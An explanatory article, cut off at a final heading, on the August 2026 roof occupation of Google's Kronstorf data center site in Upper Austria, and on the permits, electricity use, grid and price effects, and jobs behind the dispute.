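# The August 2026 occupation of Google's data center site in Kronstorf, Austria

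## The site and the project, from 2008 to the start of construction in April 2026

On the morning of Sunday, August 30, 2026, about 15 activists climbed onto the unfinished Google data center in Kronstorf, a small municipality in Upper Austria. They showed a banner reading "Rechenzentrum? Nein, danke!" ("Data center? No thanks!"), waved smoke torches and demanded an immediate halt to construction, according to News.at's *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Oberösterreich* (2026). The Austrian branch of Attac, an international network critical of globalization, supported them. Google had owned the land for almost 18 years and had built nothing there for most of that time.

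### Data centers, megawatts and terawatt-hours

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for online services, companies and AI systems. When someone looks up a route on Google Maps or asks a chatbot a question, most of the computing happens in a data center rather than on their phone. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center also needs cooling equipment that runs day and night. Because a power failure would cut off customers, operators install backup batteries and diesel generators.

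A hyperscale data center is a very large one run by or for a big cloud company, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. Strictly, "hyperscaler" means the company, as News.at explains, but the activists use it for the building. WOZ's *Kronstorf ist überall* (2026), a report in a Swiss weekly, says that more than fifty data centers already operate in Austria and that Kronstorf will be the first hyperscale one. Whether it is the first depends on the definition of "hyperscale", because Microsoft opened an Austrian cloud region with three data centers in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google breaks ground on its first Austrian data center 18 years later* (2026).

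The argument about Kronstorf uses two units that people often confuse. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount a site uses over a period, and equals one billion kilowatt-hours. A site's connection capacity is the most power it may draw from the grid at any moment. This is up to 150 MW for the first stage in Kronstorf, the server hall and office building now under construction. Google gives a figure of up to 500 MW for the full campus, with all planned expansion, according to *500 Megawatt für KI* in the construction magazine SOLID.

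If the first stage drew 150 MW in each of the year's 8,760 hours, it would use 1,314,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.31 TWh. At 500 MW, the full campus would use 4.38 TWh. News.at's *Anträge für Ausbau zum "Google-Campus" eingereicht* (2026) reports that Netz Oberösterreich, the regional grid operator, has published nearly the same figures, 1.31 TWh a year for the first stage and up to 4.4 TWh for the full campus. These are upper limits, and actual consumption will be lower whenever the computers or the cooling run below full load.

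### Kronstorf and its attractions

Kronstorf has about 3,500 inhabitants and is half an hour's drive south of Linz, the provincial capital. It has a town hall, a church, a hairdresser, a vet and a bank branch, and WOZ writes that Austria has dozens of places like it. Roughly 83 percent of employed residents commute elsewhere, according to PPC Land.

Google's site is about two kilometers southwest of the center of Kronstorf, beside the main road to Steyr. It borders farmland to the north and east, and the nearest homes are about 300 meters to the south. These details come from the trade permit for the first stage, *Errichtung und Betrieb eines Rechenzentrums im Standort Kronstorf* (2025), issued by the district authority, Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land.

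Electricity is the most obvious reason to build here. The site borders on a substation that connects it to the high-voltage grid. Google's side told the authorities in 2020 that local suppliers estimated the main supply would fail once in 306 years, according to a decision by the provincial administration, Land Oberösterreich's *Versorgung eines Rechenzentrums mit Notstrom und Kühlwasser in der Marktgemeinde Kronstorf* (2020). The site is also about 800 meters from the river Enns, where Google plans to take cooling water from wells on the bank. Several hydroelectric plants stand along the river. In *Google Eyes Austria for New Data Center* (2008), the trade journalist Rich Miller pointed out that these plants would suit Google's wish for renewable power. However, they feed the general grid, so being close to them does not by itself reserve their output for Google.

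Google's own explanations have been more general. In 2008 a spokesperson praised the business environment, the infrastructure, the economic development team and the chance of finding good staff, and the company gave much the same reasons in 2022. Fudzilla's *Google annexes Austria* (2008) reports that Google said it had looked at sites in a dozen European countries.

### The purchase and the long pause

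In 2007, before Google bought the site, Kronstorf wanted to rezone about 80 hectares as business land for a single company. The company planned several buildings in which computers would process data, and the plan included diesel generators, cooling water and up to 200 jobs. The municipality asked the province whether the project required an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a single procedure that examines all of a project's environmental effects before it can get a permit. On October 16, 2007, the province decided that it did not (Land Oberösterreich, *Widmung eines Betriebsbaugebietes mit 80 ha und Ansiedlung eines Betriebs*, 2007). The decision does not name the company, but the project it describes closely resembles Google's later one.

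Google's name became public the following May. Simon Kopf, an executive at a technology firm in Kronstorf, wrote on Twitter that Google had negotiated the purchase of 60 hectares, and local media and blogs took up the story (Miller, 2008, in *Reports*). In November 2008 Google confirmed that it had bought 185 acres (about 75 hectares) of land, though most later accounts put the area at 70 hectares. The news agency AFP initially reported that the company had also confirmed it would build. Google corrected this the same day, saying it was evaluating the site and had "no immediate plans to start building".

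Even so, expectations remained high. The newspaper Kurier expected an investment of about 100 million euros within two years, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google to build data center in Austria*; other reports of the time ranged from tens of millions to 200 million. In March 2009 Viktor Sigl, then the province's economy minister, listed Google in Kronstorf among the top business settlements of the previous year in Land Oberösterreich's *INKOBA ProAktiv* (2009). INKOBA is the Upper Austrian scheme under which neighboring municipalities, in this case Kronstorf and Hargelsberg, develop business land together. The whole scheme then had 233 hectares across the province, so a purchase of 70 or 75 hectares was large by comparison.

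After the sale, the land remained fields. Meanwhile, the province kept trying to attract data centers. At a press conference in March 2017, it advertised connected sites of up to 50 hectares for them and praised its energy mix (Land Oberösterreich, 2017). Google's purchase contract had obliged it to build by a certain date, which it missed. The INKOBA association and the province's business agency therefore had part of the sale reversed, according to The International's *Google Advances Data Center Project in Upper Austria*. Google gave back 20 hectares and kept 50, in 2018 according to PPC Land. In 2024, the drugstore chain dm took almost half of the returned land for a distribution center, this time with a right to build instead of ownership. The two mayors said this would secure "long-term public oversight".

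The site covers 497,729 square meters, or just under 50 hectares, according to the 2020 decision, though some recent articles still give 70 hectares. The project appears in official files, including that decision, under the name Volo zwei GmbH, a company with an address in Vienna that owns the land and applies for the permits.

Work continued during the silence. The documents attached to the trade permit include a draft operating agreement with Netz Oberösterreich from April 2019, a draft grid access contract from March 2020 and a substation plan from September 2022. In 2020 Volo zwei also obtained a ruling from the province that the project needed no EIA. Its application described a campus of several buildings, which it expected to build in two or three phases, so it already anticipated expansion almost six years before Google asked to build the next halls. In November 2022 Google said publicly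 that it wanted a data center in Kronstorf, as part of a new "cloud region" for Austrian customers, according to Invest in Austria's *New Google site in Austria* (2022). Construction began more than three years later.

### Who decides what

No single Austrian authority approves a data center as a whole. The municipality is responsible for building law, and its mayor is the building authority. Kronstorf also took the first step in 2007, when it set out to turn farmland into business land. Its current mayor is Christian Kolarik of the conservative Austrian People's Party (ÖVP).

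The district authority of Linz-Land decides on the trade permit for operating the plant. For the first stage, it had studies of noise, air pollution, fire safety and emergency power. The authority applies federal law on behalf of the federal administration when it decides on this permit, so the province's politicians did not vote on it. The province decides on water use and granted the permit for cooling water on February 7, 2025 (Land Oberösterreich, 2025). The provincial government also issues the screening decision, a formal ruling on whether a project needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA). But it has to apply the list of project types and thresholds in the federal EIA act, which only the federal parliament can change.

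The first stage received its permits over the winter of 2025–26. Groundwork had already begun by August 2025, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Google Starts Work on New Data Center in Austria*. The district authority held its oral hearing on December 13 and issued the trade permit on December 16. At the end of January 2026, Kolarik announced that the building procedure had also ended in approval. The trade magazine Capacity, which quoted him, reported that Google had not yet commented. Both permits were still open to objections, as BeBeez reported, and so were not yet legally binding.

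The district authority approved a single-story hall of 289 by 101 meters, about 11 meters high, with a planted flat roof and solar panels. Cooling towers, emergency generators, battery housings and small technical buildings surround it. The 29,000 square meters of computing space cited in press reports is roughly the area of the entire main building. The fire safety section of the permit lists 25,647 square meters of computer halls, with offices and maintenance rooms taking up the rest. The main building covers about 6 percent of Google's 50 hectares, but cooling, power equipment and roads need a good deal more land.

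### The groundbreaking and the politicians

Groundbreaking took place on April 23, 2026. In its announcement, Google (2026) said the data center would meet growing demand for its digital services and AI, and named Search, YouTube, Maps and its office software, Workspace. It promised 100 direct jobs, an information center for residents, a fund for the river Enns and free waste heat for eligible partners once they are found. The announcement did not state the data center's electric power or cost. Within the week, press reports put the power at up to 150 MW. One of them, Vindobona's *Digital Milestone in Upper Austria* (2026), said nearly two decades of speculation were coming to an end.

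Two members of the provincial government, both from the ÖVP, took part in the ceremony. Governor Thomas Stelzer called Google's decision "a powerful signal" for Upper Austria as a place for business and innovation. Markus Achleitner, the minister for economic affairs, who has become the project's main defender, said such investments were now possible because the province had secured suitable land early. Kolarik looked back on the work since 2008 and stressed that all decisions about the site had been unanimous.

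That unanimity did not extend to the provincial government. Stefan Kaineder, its minister for the environment and climate, leads the Greens in Upper Austria. In a July 2026 press release from his party, APA-OTS's *Kaineder zu Google-Rechenzentrum Kronstorf* (2026), he said that many citizens had written to him or called him about Kronstorf and that he understood their criticism. He objected mainly to the location, saying that Google was covering some of the most fertile farmland with concrete, which he called typical of the province's planning policy. He also thought it wrong that projects of this size need no EIA because the federal act does not cover data centers.

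Kaineder called Achleitner the minister responsible for the permit and demanded that he and Google inform the public properly. This is a fair description of Achleitner's political responsibility, since no one in the government had promoted the project more. It is less exact legally, because the district authority issued the trade permit and the municipality issued the building permit. Kaineder also complained about a gap in the EIA act, but neither he nor Achleitner can close it because the act is federal law.

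## July 2026, when Google applied to expand, and the dispute over electricity

Eleven weeks after the groundbreaking, the public learned that Google wanted to build far more than the hall under construction. On July 9, 2026, *Google baut in Österreich einen Europa-Standort* (Loy, 2026), an article in the tabloid Kronen Zeitung, reported that plans had leaked for a billion-euro project that would put Kronstorf alongside Dublin, London and Zurich.

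The next day Google confirmed only one figure, a maximum capacity of 500 MW if the site were fully built. It did not give the annual electricity use, the number of jobs or the size of the investment, according to Kurier's *Wirbel um Mega-Rechenzentrum von Google in Oberösterreich* (2026). The company said its infrastructure had to grow because demand for its services was rising.

Politicians and environmental groups reacted within a day. Kaineder, the Green minister, pointed out that the province's EIA authority belonged to his department and had no official information about the project. Martin Winkler, who leads the Social Democrats (SPÖ) in Upper Austria and sits in the provincial government, called the project "a great economic opportunity" but said it must not endanger the electricity supply of residents and existing businesses. Greenpeace called it a "frontal attack on climate goals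 and security of supply". The residents' group BIRK called a rally at the building site for July 17.

On July 28 Achleitner confirmed that Google had applied to the municipality for a building permit and to the district authority for a trade permit. The applications cover two more halls with emergency generators and a substation. The applicant is again Volo zwei, which belongs to Raiden Unlimited Company, an Irish Google subsidiary, according to trend's *Google in Kronstorf* (2026). Achleitner expected that Google could have all its permits in the second half of 2027.

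Achleitner also said that about four weeks earlier, Google had "surprisingly" told him and Governor Stelzer that it would apply for the expansion right away. The timing may well have surprised the province, since Google had only just started on the first hall, but the idea of an expansion can hardly have, given the campus plan the province had ruled on in 2020. By his account, he and Stelzer knew of the plan more than a week before the newspapers did. Kaineder, a member of the same government, was still complaining on July 10 that his officials had received nothing official.

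### How much electricity the site could use

Google has published no consumption figure, so the debate relies on estimates by others. The best known are the upper limits from the grid operator, Netz Oberösterreich: 1.31 TWh a year for the first stage and 4.4 TWh for the full campus. It equated the first stage's maximum with the consumption of 375,000 households, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. All of Upper Austria, including its industry and transport, used 14 TWh in 2024, according to Kurier's *Google in Kronstorf* (2026). The full campus could therefore use nearly a third as much as the whole province does now, or about 24 percent of the new total.

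The following table adds the results for lower average loads.

| Average load | First stage (150 MW) | Full campus (500 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.31 TWh, or 375,000 households | 4.38 TWh, or 1.25 million households |
| 80 percent | 1.05 TWh, or 300,000 households | 3.50 TWh, or 1 million households |
| 60 percent | 0.79 TWh, or 225,000 households | 2.63 TWh, or 750,000 households |

Published estimates may disagree largely because they assume different loads. *Google in Kronstorf* (Peterlik 2026), an article in the news magazine profil, gave up to 3.5 TWh a year for the enlarged site, which corresponds to an average load of 80 percent. The first estimate after the leak, 1.5 to 2 TWh, would mean a load of 34 to 46 percent. Kurier compared that estimate with the 5.16 TWh that customers in all of Austria used in May. This exaggerates the data center's relative consumption, because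 it compares a year of the site's use with one month of the country's.

Google needs enough connection capacity for a hot afternoon when every computer is busy and the cooling is running hardest. The site uses less power in most hours, and a new hall fills with computers only gradually.

It is uncertain how far below the ceiling the real load will stay. *Rechenkapazität als strategischer Standortfaktor und Hebel der digitalen Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Koch, Graf and Rabong, 2026), a policy note from the Viennese research institute EcoAustria, assumes an average load of 60 percent for a 140 MW data center. A group of grid operators that includes Netz Oberösterreich expects more, writing in the press release *Datacenter und Digitalisierung* (APA-OTS, 2026) that data centers will draw close to their maximum around the clock. For Kronstorf, 60 percent may be too high in the first years but too low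 once the halls are full, because Google justifies the site partly with AI, which can keep machines busy for long stretches.

Even the low estimates are large by Austrian standards. *Wie viel Strom so ein Rechenzentrum frisst und woher er kommt* (Kotrba, 2026) cites Martin Madlo, head of the Austrian Data Center Association, as saying that the country's roughly 50 existing data centers have a combined connection capacity of 100 MW, and puts their consumption at 1.4 TWh a year. The two figures are inconsistent, since a 100 MW load running continuously uses only 0.88 TWh a year. The first stage at full load would nearly double the electricity use of Austrian data centers if the consumption figure is correct, and would be larger than all of them combined if the capacity figure is correct.

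### Does it exceed the use of all households in Upper Austria?

In June, before the leak, Prchal (2026) wrote in *Wie Rechenzentren unsere Stromversorgung ans Limit bringen* that the finished data center would use more electricity than all households in Upper Austria together. Only the first stage was publicly known at that time, and the claim is wrong for that stage. Upper Austria has about 1.5 million inhabitants and the average Austrian household has only a little over two people, so the state has far more than 375,000 households.

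The province has between 650,000 and 700,000 households. If each uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, together they use about 2.3 to 2.5 TWh. The first stage at full load would use a little more than half that amount.

The claim is probably true for the full campus. At full load, the campus would use almost twice as much electricity as the households, and it would use more than them at any average load above roughly 55 percent. That threshold is higher where households use more electricity because many people heat with it or charge a car at home. At 4,500 kilowatt-hours per household, the campus would need an average load of about 70 percent to use more than the households.

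In April, Kurier's headline about the groundbreaking compared the hall's electricity consumption to that of 100,000 households. Three months later, the grid operator's maximum was almost four times that for the same hall and more than twelve times that for the full campus. Both figures could be honest, because the first estimated expected use and the second was a theoretical maximum. But Google could have prevented the confusion by publishing its own forecast.

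### Whether the grid can carry it

The grid connection for the first stage already exists. Netz Oberösterreich began planning it in 2018, obtained approval in 2019 and had it ready in 2022, four years before the groundbreaking. It delivers 150 MW at a substation called Kronstorf West. Because the connection serves only the data center, the operator billed Google's side for the entire cost and has been paid, according to APA-OTS. Google's own substation on the site lowers the voltage from 110 to 13.8 kilovolts, according to the plans listed in the trade permit from the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land.

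When critics raised concerns in July about the grid connection for the other 350 MW, Achleitner replied that connection was possible according to E-Control, Austria's energy regulator. Austrian Power Grid (APG), which runs the national high-voltage grid, told Kotrba that the expansion requires a new 380-kilovolt line to the data center, which could start operating in 2032 at the earliest and which Google would have to pay for. These statements are compatible if Achleitner meant that a connection can be built, but not if he meant that the capacity is available now.

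At the beginning of September, Netz Oberösterreich still had no concrete request for more than 150 MW, although Google had filed its applications for the halls in July. If Google gets its permits in 2027 and builds at the speed planned for the first hall, the new halls could be standing around 2029 or 2030, two years or more before the line is ready. Unless the grid operators can provide extra power in the meantime, all three halls would have to share 150 MW.

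APG and two regional operators are replacing the old 110-kilovolt supply of central Upper Austria with a 220-kilovolt ring, a project often confused with Google's. The ring passes through Kronstorf and will cost about 800 million euros. APG's *Energy security for central Upper Austria* attributes it mainly to the age of the old grid, the growth of the region and the electrification of industry, above all of the steelmaker voestalpine, which plans to start its first electric arc furnace in Linz in 2027. Prchal's claim that APG had to build the ring for Kronstorf therefore overstates Google's role. The first sections went into service in November 2026, and the rest should follow by 2030.

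Data centers do benefit from the ring, however. In an April presentation of its grid plan, APG (2026) said the ring would make possible up to 1,000 MW of data centers, up to 1,000 MW of battery storage, and up to about 600 MW for industry and furnaces. The figure for data centers is twice that for the full campus.

Google also competes with customers elsewhere in Austria for grid capacity. Steininger and Groll (2026), in *Woher der Strom in Zukunft kommen soll*, report connection requests of up to 30,000 MW, about three times Austria's peak demand. Gerhard Christiner, the head of APG, told them that the existing grid could not cope even if only some of the projects went ahead. The comparison with peak demand overstates the problem, because wind and solar plants, which feed electricity into the grid, account for about a third of the requests, and batteries, which both draw and feed in, account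 for more than another third. Data centers account for about 2,500 MW on APG's list.

By September, though, the regional operators in Upper Austria, Lower Austria, Vienna and Burgenland reported data center requests of almost 6,000 MW, as much as those four provinces draw now. Michael Haselauer, the managing director of Netz Oberösterreich, warned that electricity use there could double within a very short time. Many of the requests will come to nothing. A permit is worth millions, so it attracts what the operators call "soldiers of fortune". But operators serve requests in the order they arrive, and a promise of capacity usually has no end date, so even a speculative project can take capacity from a later, real one. The data center association expects that Austria will need only about 500 MW of additional data centers, as much as Google names for Kronstorf alone.

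### What "100 percent renewable" can mean

In July, Achleitner reported that Google had told the province it would focus on "100 percent renewable energy". Negotiations over supply contracts were still under way. The data center will draw the same mix of electricity from the grid as its neighbors, so the phrase can only describe what Google buys.

A data center operator usually signs long-term contracts, known as power purchase agreements, with producers that generate as much renewable electricity over a year as the data center uses. The operator then counts its consumption as covered. Google told Prchal that it offsets the consumption of all its data centers with renewable energy in this way, but did not answer when asked whether it also buys carbon certificates. Kotrba explains that the suppliers may be anywhere in the connected European grid. When there is too little wind or sun, other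 power plants fill the gap, including ones that burn fuel.

If Google covered the first stage entirely with solar contracts, the solar parks would produce far more than 150 MW around noon in July and nothing on a January night, when the computers would still be running. Production would match consumption over the year, but gas-fired plants might still have to run for Kronstorf all winter. Round-the-clock carbon-free supply is a stricter standard than annual matching. It requires enough carbon-free generation on the data center's grid in every hour, which takes a combination of sources and usually storage. It also permits nuclear power, so it is not quite the same as "renewable" supply. Google's statement to the province, as Achleitner relayed it, does not make clear which standard will apply in Kronstorf.

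It also matters whether the contracts lead to new power plants. If Google buys the output of a hydroelectric plant that has stood on the Enns for decades, the plant's earlier customers have to get their electricity elsewhere. Google says its purchase contracts support new generation projects in Austria, but judging that claim would require knowing how much new generation they add, and when.

A modern wind turbine in Austria produces roughly 15 to 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, so matching the electricity consumption at full load would take about 65 to 90 turbines for the first stage and about 220 to 290 for the full campus. The solar panels on the hall would produce only some 6 million kilowatt-hours a year even if they covered the whole roof, or half a percent of the first stage's maximum consumption.

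The dispute over Kronstorf has therefore also become one over wind power. Peterlik contrasts the provincial government's hostility to wind turbines with its calm about large data centers. The government, a coalition of the ÖVP and the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), can correctly reply that the electricity market is European and that Google may buy wind power from another province or country, but that power has to reach Upper Austria over lines that are already congested at times. Winkler wants the province itself to build wind farms, solar plants on farmland and large storage facilities.

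### Would electricity become more expensive?

The activists who occupied the roof in August warned that the data center would drive up electricity prices. An Austrian electricity bill consists of the price of the energy, grid charges, and taxes and levies. The data center could affect the first two, each in a different way.

On the wholesale market, producers offer electricity for each interval of the following day. The exchange accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand, and the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for all. A large new customer increases demand, so the exchange has to accept more expensive offers. On a sunny spring day the next offer costs hardly more and the price barely moves, but on a dark, windless January evening it may come from an expensive gas plant, which raises the price for everyone.

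Imports soften this effect as long as the lines have spare capacity, which they often lacked between October 2025 and February 2026. *Netzausbau wirkt* (Christiner 2026) reports that electricity in that period cost an average of 118 euros per megawatt-hour in Austria and 97 euros in Germany, and that the two prices differed in 93 percent of the intervals. APG blames a lack of transmission capacity. As a grid company it has an interest in that explanation, but the gap itself is visible in market prices. When the lines are full, the cheaper German power cannot fully supply an additional customer in Kronstorf.

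The activists' claim that the data center would raise electricity prices is therefore plausible, provided that Google's contracts do not add an equal amount of new generation at the right times. The size of the increase is harder to judge. At full load, the first stage would add 1.7 percent to Austria's annual consumption of about 75 TWh, and the full campus 5.8 percent. For a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, each additional euro per megawatt-hour on the wholesale price adds 3.50 euros a year before tax, if the supplier passes it on. Even an increase as large as last winter's entire price gap between Austria and Germany would cost such a household about 73 euros a year. A single data center of 150 MW is very unlikely to raise prices that much. Together with the steelworks and the other new customers, the full campus could noticeably raise prices in winter hours when supply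 is tight.

Electricity prices could still fall while the data center grows. APG is strengthening the power line to Germany in stages and wants to finish by December 2027. According to its own simulation, the strengthened line would have removed 40 to 60 percent of the extra cost caused by the price gap last winter. The data center would then make the price reduction smaller, and customers might never see an increase on their bills that they could trace to Google.

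The dispute over grid charges is about who pays for new lines. Haselauer says that the general public does not pay for grid expansion that benefits individual companies. This is true of a line that serves one customer, such as the existing connection. But according to the same press release, operators may spread part of the cost of a new installation over all customers if it also benefits others. This applies to the 220-kilovolt ring, which also makes room for data centers, so households help pay for it through the grid charges that E-Control sets. But Google will pay grid charges too, and a customer that draws a steady load from existing lines covers part of their fixed costs, which reduces the share that others pay. Whether households gain or lose on balance depends on how much further expansion the campus triggers beyond the line that Google has to fund, and nobody has published that calculation.

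### Billions of euros, a hundred jobs and an AI cluster

Achleitner calls the campus the "largest single project in the history of Upper Austria" and puts the investment at several billion euros. Google has not confirmed a sum, but the order of magnitude is credible. According to Koch and colleagues, the industry estimates that a data center whose operator rents out space costs about 10 million euros per megawatt, including cooling and power supply but not the computers. On that basis, the first stage would cost 1.5 billion euros and the full campus 5 billion. Part of this would go to construction, electrical engineering and machinery companies, many of which may be Austrian.

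The benefits become smaller once construction ends. Google promises 100 direct jobs, which matches the EcoAustria note's figure for a data center about the size of the first stage. At 10 million euros per megawatt, construction would cost 15 million euros for every permanent job. The trade permit is also consistent with a small staff. It lists a maximum of about 160 people on the entire site and 61 parking spaces for cars. In July Google declined to say how many jobs the expansion would add. Koch and colleagues, who favor more data centers, concede that a factory using as much land or energy would employ more people.

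Supporters therefore point to jobs outside the data center. The policy note cites a German government estimate of about 20 jobs at IT service companies for every job in a data center, and a survey in which experts expected at least three more in the immediate surroundings. For Kronstorf this would mean about 2,000 additional jobs by the first estimate, or at least 300 by the second. The lower number is the safer guide to what the region could expect, because IT service companies need not be near the computers they use. A firm in Frankfurt, for example, will be able to rent computing power in Kronstorf.

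Andreas Auinger, a business informatics specialist and dean at the university of applied sciences in Steyr, sees a "historic opportunity" for an AI cluster in Upper Austria and thinks Google could provide a decisive impetus. Such a cluster is a concentration of AI companies and researchers who benefit from being near one another. The region has something to build on, including Auinger's own institution. But Koch and colleagues warn that clusters form where companies bring skilled staff as well as computers. They recommend that governments train and retain specialists, organize networks and secure open access to computing power. If Upper Austria wants the cluster, it will have to do most of this itself, whether or not Google builds two more halls.

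Auinger also argues that a data center in the region would strengthen data sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data. Storing data in Austria can shorten transmission times and make it easier for a company to show where its data is kept. However, the EcoAustria note defines digital sovereignty as control without dependence on outside providers, particularly those from outside the EU, and Google is an American company. American authorities can legally demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. A hospital that moved its records from a Google data center in another EU country to Kronstorf would still depend on Google.

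## August 30, 2026, the occupation of the roof

Activists from the group "Rechenzentren? Nein danke!" climbed onto the roof of Google's first hall in Kronstorf on Sunday, August 30, 2026, about a month after Google applied to build two more. They began the occupation at 8:20 a.m., according to their press statement, which appears in Attac Österreich's *Aktivist\*innen besetzen Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf*. Linz News' *Protest* (2026), a local report posted at 9:28 that morning, gives the same time, but it follows the statement's wording so closely that it is hardly independent confirmation.

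Photographs showed about 15 people on the building, according to a report by the Austrian news agency APA published by News.at. The activists showed their banner, waved smoke torches and called for "Baustopp jetzt" ("Stop construction now"). Supporters held a rally in front of the site.

Rafael Eisler, a spokesperson for the group, was at the rally, not on the roof. About a week later, in *Rechenzentren rechnen sich nicht* (Eisler, 2026), an interview with the left-wing online magazine mosaik, he recalled that almost everyone who came past clapped, honked, waved or gave a thumbs-up. Some people stopped to talk about their worries, which included energy, groundwater, noise and the loss of soil. One driver raised a middle finger. Another car sped past to cover the group in dust and then turned into the building site, so Eisler assumed that the people in it worked there. His account is weak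 evidence of opinion in Kronstorf, because he was an organizer and people who dislike a protest often just drive on.

### Where the accounts differ

Tips' *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf*, a report in a regional free newspaper, puts the number of protesters at about 20. Tips counted the people on the site and in front of it, while APA's figure of 15 covers those on the building. If both numbers are right, about five people stood at the gate. By either count, the protest was small. Nearly 100 people had come to a rally beside the site on July 17, as Stadler reported in *„Google kassiert Profit, Kronstorf die Folgen“* (2026), and Euronews' *400 people rally against Google data centre in rural Austria* (2026) reports 400 at a rally in September.

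APA and Tips call the event a "Protestaktion" (protest action), while the activists and Linz News call it an occupation, which usually means entering a place without the owner's consent and staying to hold it. The activists entered, but it is unclear how long they stayed. APA's report, last updated at 11:41, does not say whether anyone was still on the roof by then, and neither APA nor Linz News describes how the protest ended. In its interview published on September 7, mosaik referred to the occupation in the past tense.

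Attac and Linz News both reported that the activists occupied the roof of the building site, though their headlines said the activists had occupied the Google data center, which could suggest that it was already operating. Google had broken ground four months earlier and no servers were running, so the activists could not interrupt any of its services. They probably did not delay much construction work either, because it was a Sunday.

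APA also wrote that the activists specifically wanted to prevent the expansion Google had applied for in July. In their statement, however, they demanded a halt for Kronstorf as a whole, including the already permitted hall they were standing on.

There was also some confusion about who spoke for the activists. Austria Compass' *Aktivisták foglalták el a Google építési területét* (2026), a short report on a Hungarian-language news site, introduces David Walch as a spokesperson and attributes the activists' demand for disclosure to him. Walch speaks for Attac, and he commented on the protest separately, giving a different reason for stopping the project.

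### No known charges

Eisler and Tips describe the rally as registered. In Austria, organizers do not need a permit for a rally, but they have to notify the authorities at least 48 hours in advance. On the police notification form, they enter the names and addresses of the organizer and a deputy, the exact location, the start and end times, the expected number of participants and the number of stewards. If the organizers in Kronstorf met the deadline, the authorities knew by Friday that people would gather at the site.

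Tips treats the whole protest as part of the registered rally, but the registration can hardly have covered the roof. Registering a rally does not entitle anyone to enter private property, and the site belongs to Google's subsidiary Volo zwei. Supporters at the gate were therefore in a much safer legal position than the people on the building.

In Austria, climbing onto someone else's building site is generally criminal trespass only if it involves force or the threat of force. Otherwise, the owner usually has to sue in civil court for disturbance of possession within 30 days. The police can also dissolve an assembly, and anyone who then refuses to leave risks an administrative fine.

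No charges, fines or lawsuits are publicly known to have followed the occupation, and APA's report mentions no police operation, injuries or damage. The police, Google, Mayor Kolarik and the provincial government do not appear to have reacted publicly. Silence would have made sense for Google, since taking the 15 activists to court would have given them more of the attention they wanted. Construction continued, and excavators were at work in mid-November, according to Vindobona's *Dispute Over Noise, Cooling Water, and Electricity* (2026).

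### The four demands

The activists addressed the provincial government of Upper Austria and the federal government, and made four demands:

1. an immediate halt to construction in Kronstorf and to all planned data centers in Austria;
2. disclosure of the construction plans and of what data centers will be used for;
3. no training of military and surveillance technologies in Austrian data centers;
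4. no technology for genocide, occupation and apartheid.

Neither government can simply order the halt. The first stage already has its permits, and politicians cannot withdraw a valid permit just because they have changed their minds. The expansion has no permits yet, but the authorities have to approve it if it meets the legal requirements. A halt to all planned data centers would almost certainly need a new federal law. The federal government could propose one, but parliament would have to pass it, and companies that had already bought land or obtained permits would probably challenge it in court.

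Such a law would affect far more than Google, because the data center requests on the national grid operator's list add up to five times the capacity of the full Kronstorf campus. The activists' demand applies to all of these projects, whatever their size or purpose.

The activists' statement is inconsistent about disclosure. In the subheading they call for the publication of contracts, but in the list of demands they ask for construction plans and intended uses. Construction plans would not show who will use the computers, and the trade permit already covers much about the building, including the parking spaces. Contracts with cloud customers would answer more of the activists' questions, but they are normally confidential, and even full disclosure would soon be out of date because customers come and go.

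The demand on military and surveillance training applies only to data centers in Austria, while the one on genocide, occupation and apartheid has no such limit. The activists link the latter to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and they also object to the company's contracts with the Pentagon. Both objections concern Google's business abroad, as the hall in Kronstorf is not yet in operation. The fourth demand is missing from both News.at's report and the statement's subheading.

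### Heat, drought and electricity

An unnamed spokeswoman for the group justified the protest mainly on climate grounds, which she summed up as "no AI bunkers in the climate crisis". She described drought, record temperatures, hundreds of heat deaths and billions in damage to agriculture as the new normal. At such a time, she said, Austria could not sustain the "absurd" energy and land use of hyperscale data centers.

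Her argument had some urgency that summer. At 8:04 that morning, 16 minutes before the group says the occupation began, Austria Compass posted a headline about a record number of heat deaths in Austria. But no single data center can measurably change Austrian summers, and the Kronstorf center will use electricity from a grid with a high share of renewable power.

The argument is stronger if it is about which uses of electricity should come first. Electricity that runs computers cannot also replace coal in a steelworks or oil in a home's heating system. While clean electricity and grid capacity are scarce, a large new customer can make that replacement slower or more expensive. The more new generation Google's purchase contracts add, the weaker this objection becomes. Google could also point out that large data centers often need less electricity per computation than the small server rooms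 they replace, but much AI computing is new demand and replaces nothing. The objection to building on farmland applies regardless of where the electricity comes from.

The activists also warned of rising electricity prices, and of noise and heat for people living nearby. In the interview, Eisler cited reports that electricity had become three or even four times as expensive around data centers in the United States, accused their operators of forming cartels with energy companies, and predicted the same for Austria if nobody acted.

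A tripling would add 2,100 euros a year for a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year at about 30 cents each. If the price rose by last winter's entire wholesale price gap between Austria and Germany, the same household would pay 73 euros more a year, so the Austrian figures don't come close to supporting Eisler's prediction.

### Attac's case for democratic control

Attac declared its solidarity with the protesters and published their statement with a comment by Walch, but did not present the occupation as its own. The network began in France in 1998 with a campaign for a tax on financial transactions and now works on many other subjects. Its Austrian branch is campaigning against the arms race and for democratic control of the energy supply, and both campaigns overlap with the dispute over Kronstorf.

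Walch argued that rapid technological development must not lead to even more digital surveillance, polarization, speculation and resource use. He said that digital infrastructure should be a public commons under democratic control, and that the Kronstorf project therefore had to stop too.

This reasoning leads to the same demand as the activists', but different changes would address the two objections. Much of Walch's objection would disappear if a public body took over the campus and elected representatives decided what it could be used for. The activists' main objection would remain, because a publicly owned data center of the same size would use just as much land and electricity. A small private data center running entirely on new solar and wind power would largely satisfy the climate argument, but Attac could still object to its ownership.

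Supporters of the project can reply that elected representatives have already had a say in how the land is used, and that their decisions were unanimous according to the mayor, but those decisions gave Kronstorf no influence over what Google will compute there or for whom. In the comment, Walch does not specify what democratic control would involve. It could mean public ownership or only stricter rules for private operators, and halting construction would not bring about either.

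### The residents' group was not involved

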